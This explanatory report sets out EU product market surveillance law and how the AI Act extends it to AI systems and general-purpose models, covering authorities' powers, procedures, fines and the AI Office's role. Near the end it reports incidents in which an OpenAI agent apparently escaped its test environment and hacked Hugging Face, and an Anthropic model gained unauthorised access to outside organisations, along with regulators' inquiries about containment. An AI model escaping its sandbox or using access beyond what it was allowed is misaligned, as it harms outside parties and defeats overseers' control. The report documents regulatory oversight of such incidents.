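# EU product market surveillance and its application to AI systems

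## What is market surveillance in EU product law, and what can the authorities do?

In market surveillance, public authorities check products that are already on sale. In the European Union, national inspectors buy toys, phone chargers and power tools, test them, ask the companies behind them for paperwork, and order a fix or a recall when a product breaks the law or endangers people. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends this system to software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans. Many of the authorities' powers come from an older regulation, which the EU wrote with physical goods in mind.

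### From the factory to the CE mark

For most manufactured goods, no official approves a product before it goes on sale. The law for each product family sets essential requirements, which describe a result (a toy must not choke a child) and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. European standards bodies then write technical standards, and a product that follows the officially recognised ones is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check of the product against the requirements, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. For some riskier products the law requires an outside examiner, known as a notified body, but for many others the manufacturer does the whole assessment alone.

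The CE mark is therefore the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies. The Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) notes that consumer organisations still worry that shoppers mistake the mark for a seal of quality.

This common model, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. Its central part, Decision No 768/2008, is a template for later product laws. The European Commission's web page *New legislative framework* lists thirty laws that follow the template or build on it, including the AI Act and laws on lifts, fireworks, drones and batteries.

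Because the manufacturer vouches for the product, a public official may not see it until people have bought it, which makes the later checks very important.

### Why the EU rewrote the surveillance rules in 2019

The 2008 package included a chapter on market surveillance, Articles 15 to 29 of Regulation 765/2008. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* replaced that chapter with a longer set of rules, which has applied since July 2021. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, the EU gave two main reasons for the change.

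One problem was online selling. Authorities had trouble tracing products bought online, identifying who was responsible for them, and testing products they could not obtain. A seller in a third country could ship straight to the buyer, with no importer for the authority to pursue. Under the 2019 rules, a product counts as being on the EU market once an online offer targets users in the EU. Delivery areas, languages and means of payment help to show whether an offer does this; it is not enough that people in the EU can open the website. For certain product families, including toys, machinery and radio equipment, there must also be a company in the EU that keeps the compliance documents available and answers to the authority. If there is no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative in the EU to do this, the duty falls on the fulfilment company that handles the product, for example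 by storing and dispatching it.

According to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, 4.6 billion low-value consignments entered the EU in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. The Commission is already working on a successor to the 2019 rules, and the draft includes liability for online marketplaces, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

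The other reason was uneven enforcement. National authorities differed in money, coordination and legal powers, so surveillance was stricter in some countries than in others, and a company could exploit this by moving to a country with a weak authority. The European Union responded with a minimum set of powers that every member state must give its authorities. It left penalties to national law, even though the recitals list the diversity of sanctions as one of the main reasons for poor deterrence. Article 41 requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

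### The powers in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists the minimum powers that authorities must have. Each country can choose whether its authorities exercise a power on their own decision, through another public body, or after applying to a court. Some countries may therefore require a judge's approval for an inspection that officials elsewhere can authorise themselves.

The first powers on the list let an authority obtain information. It can require a company to hand over documents, technical specifications and data on a product's compliance, in any format and wherever they are stored. This includes access to embedded software, but only as far as the authority needs it to assess compliance. The authority can also demand details of the supply chain and distribution network, the number of units on the market, and other models with the same technical characteristics. An inspector who finds one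 dangerous charger can use the information about other models to trace the same design under different names. The authority can also find out who owns a website if that is relevant to the investigation.

Inspectors can also arrive unannounced, check products physically, and enter any premises, land or vehicle that the company uses for its business. The authority can open an investigation on its own initiative, without a complaint. It can acquire samples, inspect them and reverse-engineer them for evidence. It may buy them under a cover identity so that the seller doesn't know to send the inspector a good unit, though the recitals reserve this for cases where the evidence cannot be obtained by other means.

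An authority can also order a company to end a breach or remove a risk. If the company fails to do so, or the problem persists, the authority can restrict or prohibit sales, or order a withdrawal or recall. It can also impose penalties under national law. If nothing else will eliminate a serious risk, it can require that online content about the product be removed or that the site show visitors a clear warning. If no one complies, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the site.

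Authorities cannot check every product, so Article 11 of the regulation requires them to choose their targets by risk, using factors such as likely hazards, the company's past record, consumer complaints and media reports. Imports can also be stopped earlier, at the border. Border authorities must suspend the release of a product that lacks the required documents or looks unsafe, and then notify the market surveillance authority. If that authority does not ask them within four working days to maintain the suspension, they release the product, provided the other customs formalities are in order.

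### Corrective action, and its limits

Under Article 16, an authority must act if it finds that a product, in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use, either is liable to compromise users' health or safety or does not conform to the law. A phone charger that overheats would probably meet both conditions, but one is enough. Even a safe product can be unlawful because its paperwork is wrong.

The authority must then, without delay, require the company to take corrective action within a set period. The regulation offers a menu:

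- bring the product into compliance, or make sure that it no longer presents a risk;
- keep it off the market;
- withdraw or recall it immediately and alert the public;
- destroy it or make it inoperable;
- add warnings to it;
- meet certain conditions before selling it;
- alert the users at risk.

The authority may choose the last three only if the danger is limited to certain conditions or certain users. It could not, for example, choose a warning label for a charger that may catch fire in anyone's home.

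The European Union defines a withdrawal in Article 3 as any measure meant to keep a product that is still in the supply chain from being "made available on the market", which means supplied commercially for distribution, consumption or use, whether or not anyone pays. A withdrawal stops the supply of chargers still in warehouses and shops. A recall is "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that has already reached the end user, such as the chargers in people's homes. The AI Act widens the definition of a recall because software cannot be physically returned.

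Authorities must use their powers in proportion to the nature of the breach and the overall harm, actual or potential. Under the recitals, they should choose the measures that are "essential to address the infringement". If the only fault is a missing address on the box, a corrected label should be enough, and a recall would be hard to justify.

The company also has a right to be heard under Article 18, with at least 10 working days to respond before the authority takes a measure. The authority must state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the company which legal remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

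Authorities have a faster procedure for products that present a serious risk, which the regulation defines as one whose combined probability and severity call for rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. Article 19 requires the authority to prohibit sales of such a product, or to have it withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would eliminate the risk. The authority must base its decision on a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. It cannot find a serious risk merely because a competitor sells a safer product. If the reasons for the measure or its effects extend beyond one country, Article 20 requires the authority to notify the Commission immediately, and it must also report voluntary steps that a company takes against a serious risk.

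### How authorities share cases

Because goods move freely between member states, authorities need to share their findings. They record their in-depth checks in a shared database, the information and communication system for market surveillance (ICSMS), along with test reports, corrective actions and any injury reports they already have. Serious risks go into a separate alert system, Safety Gate, which appears in the 2019 regulation under its older name, RAPEX. Ashton counts 4,671 Safety Gate alerts for 2025, 36% of them for cosmetics. When one authority finds a product non-compliant, the others must presume the same unless their own investigation indicates otherwise. An authority that cannot obtain certain information can ask a counterpart in another country, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant but may refuse on limited grounds. The Union Product Compliance Network brings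 the national authorities and the Commission together to set common priorities and organise joint testing. It works by consensus and its decisions are only recommendations, so it cannot make a reluctant authority open a case.

### The AI Act's categories and dates

The AI Act fits AI into this structure by treating an AI system much like a product. It defines a system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside a system, such as the language model that generates a chatbot's replies. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many systems, have their own chapter in the Act, with extra duties for the most capable ones, those that pose systemic risk.

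The provider, which corresponds to the manufacturer, develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants. Traditional product law places few duties on such users, but the AI Act gives deployers duties of their own.

An AI system's legal obligations depend on its risk. Article 5 bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet the strictest requirements. A system can be classified as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, biometrics, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice,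 but a provider can avoid this classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, providers of systems that generate images or text must mark the output as artificial. Most remaining systems have very few obligations under the Act.

The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and so were many national authorities. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start dates. It also gave the Commission's AI Office the surveillance powers over many systems built on general-purpose models, while national authorities keep them for most others. The main dates below come from the amended Article 113, reprinted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*,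 and from the transitional rules in Article 111.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on governance, notified bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, including market surveillance, transparency duties and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
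| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

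Authorities have had their powers over AI systems since August 2026, but they have no high-risk requirements to enforce until December 2027. Until then, they can enforce only the bans, the transparency duties and a few general provisions.

Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for even longer. The rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, in 2030.

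## How do national authorities check and act against an AI system?

National authorities check AI systems with the same powers that they use on toys and chargers, which come from Regulation 2019/1020. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends that regulation's references to products to include every AI system that the Act covers, and its references to economic operators to include deployers as well as sellers (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). An employer that only uses a hiring tool can therefore face the same inspections and demands for documents as the firm that built it.

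### Which authority is responsible

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority for the Act and can choose almost any public body. According to Zenner's *The AI Act* (2024), a list of the member states' tasks, Germany chose its Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. More specialised bodies oversee several groups of AI systems.

The regulator that already oversees a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device, also oversees the AI in it. A member state may choose another body if it ensures that the two coordinate. If the law on that product has equivalent procedures for dealing with unsafe items, the regulator uses those instead of the AI Act's.

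Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the European Union moved it to Section B, which also covers cars, trains and aircraft. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products, so an authority cannot use the Act's procedures against an industrial robot with an AI safety system, for example. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on monitoring and incident reporting. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 74, which gives authorities special access to training data, so machinery inspectors will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation and the 2019 powers.

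Financial supervisors are responsible for high-risk systems that banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms sell or use, but only if the system is directly connected with a financial service. The banking supervisor would oversee a bank's credit-scoring system, while the general authority would probably oversee the software the bank uses to hire cashiers. A state may choose a different body if it ensures coordination.

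To supervise high-risk systems used in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections, the state must choose either its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. That authority may not interfere with judges in their judicial work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, also supervises the AI systems they use. The AI Office alone supervises many systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms.

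### Access to data and source code

Software often runs on a server that the inspector never sees. The AI Act therefore lets authorities remotely exercise two of their powers under the 2019 regulation, which are to make unannounced inspections and to acquire samples, including under a cover identity. An inspector could presumably open an ordinary customer account and test a hosted system from the office.

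Article 74(12) requires providers of high-risk systems to give the authority full access to their documentation and to the data sets they used to train, validate and test the system, when the authority needs it for its work. The access can be remote, for example through a programming interface.

Source code has stronger protection. Under Article 74(13) the authority must give reasons for its request and meet both of these conditions:

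- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements;
- it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

The authority must keep what it obtains confidential, ask only for data that it strictly needs, and delete the data afterwards. These limits protect trade secrets and make source code a last resort. Authorities can hardly meet the first condition for access to source code before December 2027, because it refers to the high-risk requirements.

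### What prompts a case

Much of the evidence will come from the provider. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. A provider that learns its system presents a risk must notify the authority. Zenner lists similar duties for importers and deployers.

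Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The outer limits run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
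- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement".

A widespread infringement is a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states, for example because the same operator commits it in at least three of them at once. The provider can meet any of these deadlines by submitting an incomplete report and completing it later. It must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives overwritten training data and modified log files as examples to consider.

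The same draft would narrow the reporting duty for breaches of fundamental rights to those that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale", because the European Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A single unfair rejection would probably not be reportable.

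A case can also start with a complaint from outside the company. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authority, even if the breach did not affect them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article sets no deadline and does not require a decision. Complainants also need an authority to complain to, and B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its supervisor in August 2026. Complainants may have better evidence than buyers of a faulty charger, because Article 86 lets a rejected job applicant, for example, ask the employer to explain what part a high-risk system played in the decision.

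Under Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain documents created or kept under the AI Act if they need them for their own work. Since the Digital Omnibus, they must request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get them from the provider or deployer. They can still approach the provider or deployer directly where other laws give them that right. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken fundamental-rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

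### A recruitment tool that discriminates

Suppose a Dutch software firm launches, in January 2028, a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm licenses the underlying language model from another company and sells the tool to employers in several countries. The high-risk rules apply in full because recruitment is an Annex III use and the tool launches after 2 December 2027. The Dutch authority handles the case because the firm does not make the model and the tool is not part of a very large online platform.

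In April an employer notices that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The case could then run as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2028 | The employer tells the provider about the pattern |
| 18 April | Last day for the provider's incident report (5 April for a widespread infringement) |
| 25 April | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures, if the report arrived on 18 April |
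| 6 June | After an evaluation and a hearing, the authority orders the provider to correct the tool |
| 27 June | The provider's time runs out, 15 working days after the order |
| 3 July | The authority bans the tool in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other member states |
| 3 October | Last day for objections |
| 3 January 2029 | Last day for the Commission's decision, if there is a dispute |

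The seven-day limit in April comes from Article 73, which refers to the measures for serious risks in the 2019 regulation. The authority could stop sales at this point if it found the risk serious enough. In this example it decides it needs more information and opens an evaluation under Article 79. An authority opens an evaluation when it has "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2019 regulation's rules for ordinary products do not explicitly mention discrimination.

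The authority might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender, then compare the rankings. It would also ask for the firm's documentation and data sets. If these are enough to establish the problem, the authority has no right to the source code. But the bias may come from the licensed model, and the firm may know little about how its supplier trained it. If this prevents the authority from finishing its investigation, it can ask the AI Office for information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

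The authority then has to connect the unfair rankings to a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias in their data and correct it, so evidence that the firm did not do this would support an order. Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation, and a difficult one could last far longer than the few weeks in the table. The firm has its usual right to be heard before the authority issues the order.

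Once the authority finds that the tool does not comply, it must require the firm to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority can set the deadline, up to a maximum of 15 working days. That is little time to retrain and retest a ranking system, so the firm might switch off the ranking feature first and repair it later. The correction must cover every copy the firm has supplied in the EU, including those outside the Netherlands.

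If the firm does not do enough in time, the authority must impose its own provisional measures, which at first apply only to the Dutch market. The authority notifies other countries, identifying the tool, the alleged breach, the risk and the firm's arguments. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the measures count as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures in their own markets without undue delay.

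An objection triggers the Article 81 procedure. The Commission consults the Dutch authority and the firm, and must decide within six months of the original notification. An objection on the last day of the objection period therefore leaves it three months. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must restrict the tool; otherwise, the Netherlands must lift the ban. For practices that Article 5 prohibits, the objection period is 30 days and the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notification.

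### Misclassified systems, compliant systems and missing paperwork

The recruitment firm might instead have claimed that its tool was not high-risk, using the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Under Article 80, the authority evaluates such a claim and, if it disagrees, requires the provider to meet the high-risk rules and take corrective action by a deadline the authority sets. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines. So does one that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements, even if it later complies. Authorities can look for suspicious claims in the EU database, where providers must register exempt systems. The EU shortened these entries in 2026, but authorities can still ask the provider for its written assessment.

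Under Article 82, the authority can act against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, such as a compliant tool that disadvantages women. It must first consult the relevant fundamental-rights body. It then requires the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the measure is justified. Because the provider has not broken the Act's rules, there seems to be no basis for a fine unless it ignores the order.

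Article 83 covers formal faults: a missing or improper CE mark, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing registration or authorised representative, or unavailable technical documentation. The authority gives the provider time to correct the fault and can restrict, withdraw or recall the system only if the fault persists.

### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines, while national law determines who imposes them and whether public bodies can be fined. For larger companies, the maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

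| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% |

Small and medium-sized enterprises pay no more than the lower figure. If the recruitment firm is one of them and has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €300,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the same breach. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, but not for prohibited practices. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the number of people affected, the harm, the company's cooperation,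 and any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

### Coordination through the AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together one representative from each member state. The AI Office runs its secretariat and attends without a vote. Market surveillance authorities compare cases and methods in a standing sub-group. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations and help train national staff. It can also support joint investigations, but only if the authorities concerned agree.

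The European Artificial Intelligence Board cannot order the Dutch authority to open a case or settle a dispute over its ban. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, cites researchers who consider the Board's role limited to advice and coordination, and others who warn of uneven enforcement between countries. The briefing contrasts this with EU data protection law, which obliges national authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases through a formal "one-stop shop". Under the AI Act, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations, but not require them, where a category of high-risk system presents a serious risk in at least two countries.

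### Consumer products outside the high-risk rules

A home exercise machine with an AI coach may fall outside the high-risk rules and still injure someone. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves other product-safety law in place, and the Act's recitals describe the General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, as a safety net for such products. Since December 2024, that regulation has required companies to supply consumers only with safe products. Where a more specific EU law covers some of a product's hazards, the general regulation covers the rest. An electrical-safety law might cover the exercise machine's wiring, while the general regulation might cover an AI coach that urges users to train until they collapse.

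The regulation requires safety assessments to consider, where relevant, a product's cybersecurity and how it learns and changes. The recitals also mention the risks that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. Manufacturers must report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. Authorities can use most of the 2019 powers and publish alerts on Safety Gate. In a recall, consumers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund.

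The regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it does not cover many of the harms that AI can cause. An authority could not use it against a shopping assistant that offers higher prices to one ethnic group. It also excludes products made only for professionals unless consumers are likely to use them, so it would not cover a recruitment tool that falls outside the high-risk rules. Its definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not mention software, so it less clearly covers a standalone chatbot than a device containing AI.

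## What can the AI Office do about general-purpose models and the systems built on them?

The Dutch authority in the recruitment example can order changes to the tool but has no power over the language model inside it. Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The Office is also the market surveillance authority for many AI systems, including most chatbots that model developers sell under their own names. Its powers over models and over systems come from different parts of the Act. For example, officials can inspect the offices of a chatbot's provider, but the articles on models do not mention inspections.

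### The rules for models

Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents among the risks.

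The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines for the first year after these duties began in August 2025, according to *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over models. National authorities can ask the Commission to use this power when they need it to for their own work. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors model providers, including whether they follow approved codes of practice. The same article gives a right to complain to downstream providers, which build their own systems on someone else's model. They must describe the facts, identify the rules concerned and explain why they think the model's provider broke them. The Dutch recruitment firm could complain, for instance, if its supplier withheld the documentation it needed. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm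 represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office also gets advice from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect either of the following:

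- a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. After informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if the experts need it for their work.

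The Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts from August 2025 to August 2026, before its own enforcement powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the panel's members took office only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so they could have helped for only the last two months of that period.

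There seems to be no public report of a qualified alert up to early December 2026, although Article 90 does not require alerts to be published. The panel did hold a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The experts warned that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. The panel met again on 23 November. National authorities can also ask for its help through the AI Office.

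### Requests, evaluations and orders

Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board, to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Unlike the Act's rules for national authorities, Article 92 does not make access to source code a last resort.

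The Commission can then request measures under Article 93. It can ask a provider to:

- comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission may therefore have to evaluate such a model before it can require the provider to manage its risks better. The provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

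Article 94 gives model providers the same procedural rights as manufacturers have under the 2019 regulation, including the right to be heard.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The same maximum applies if a provider ignores a request for information, answers misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to take a requested measure, so hiding evidence of a breach does not lower the maximum fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

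### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The AI Office's authority over systems grew in stages. The 2024 version of Article 75 gave the Office power to "monitor and supervise" a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the underlying model. The article did not make this power exclusive, so a national authority could arguably have investigated the same system. It also did not set out how the AI Office could fine system providers.

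In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Office solely responsible for these systems, except those related to products under Annex I. It also proposed making the Office responsible for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission would have defined the Office's enforcement powers, including its power to fine, in a later implementing act.

The law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 kept the exclusive role but put the powers in the Act itself. It also extended the role to cases where different companies in the same undertaking, such as two subsidiaries of one group, make the model and the system. A developer therefore cannot return to national supervision by moving its chatbot business into a separate subsidiary. Four groups of systems remain with national authorities even if one undertaking makes both parts:

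- systems related to products covered by Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure, as listed in Annex III;
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under the Act's rule on financial supervision;
- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The EU's Digital Services Act generally gives this status to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office supervises these systems regardless of who made the underlying model. Under the recitals, officials should start with the risk assessments and audits that the platform already must produce under the Digital Services Act. They need the company's agreement to use information from proceedings under one law in proceedings under the other,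 which could slow cases that involve both.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. For example, an unrelated employer that uses a developer's chatbot to screen applicants is still supervised by its national authority.

### How the AI Office runs a case against a system

The AI Office may open a case based on its own suspicions or a complaint under Article 85. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision must report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority.

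National authorities can also ask the AI Office to look into a system. They must identify the company, describe the facts and give sufficient reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. The deadline applies only to this reply, and an investigation could last much longer. If the AI Office declines, the national authority has no power to take over the case against the provider.

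Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including those in Article 14 of the 2019 regulation. The Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. The company may refuse a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. It must answer a decision, and can also be fined if its answer is incomplete. It can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

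The AI Office can order a company to give access to its AI system, explain how it works, and keep relevant data and documents. It can also inspect remotely or on site. During a visit, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file.

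The right to enter buildings covers only premises in the EU. Remote access and orders to preserve data may be more useful when a developer has most of its staff and computers in California.

A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the AI Office considers them sufficient, it can make them binding under Article 75b and end the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company.

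Otherwise, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and can then adopt a decision that the company has broken the Act. The Office sets a "reasonable period" for correcting the breach, without the 15-working-day maximum that applies to national authorities. Before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system, it must notify the national authority for each affected market. Article 75c lets it impose fines up to the levels in Article 99, including for breaches that Article 99 does not list.

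The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists an inspection, fails to answer a binding request or ignores an order. A company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion takes in about €27 million a day, so it could owe up to about €1.4 million for each day it refused to comply. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including any penalties.

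### A model, a chatbot and a credit-scoring tool

The table compares a general-purpose model, a chatbot that the same developer sells, and a credit-scoring tool that a bank builds on another firm's model.

| | Model | Developer's own chatbot | Bank's credit-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Office | AI Office | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| Main powers | Articles 88 to 94 | Articles 75 to 75c | Articles 74 and 79 |
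| On-site inspection | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Usual maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices | As for the chatbot |
| Daily penalties | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | Depends on national law |

If a chatbot does not tell users that they are talking to a machine, the fault lies in the system, and the AI Office can use Article 75a. If a developer failed to assess whether its model could help hackers, the AI Office would use Articles 91 to 93. The AI Office could use both sets of powers in response to a single incident.

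The bank's supervisor, like the Dutch authority, could ask the AI Office for information about the model. Even a bank that trained its own general-purpose model would normally remain under its national supervisor, because of the exception for financial institutions.

### The first information requests

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions as Article 75a does. The title alone therefore does not show that a provider could safely ignore the letter.

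Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported this first use of the powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not say which companies had received them.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information.

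*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two speeches that month in which Virkkunen discussed the requests. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, among other topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had also asked about external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic in that speech.

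Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October, while Mätzler dates the first requests to August. Most likely, the AI Office sent general questions in August and more specific ones to the two companies by mid-October. However, the AI Office may already have asked about the incidents in August, since both had happened by then.

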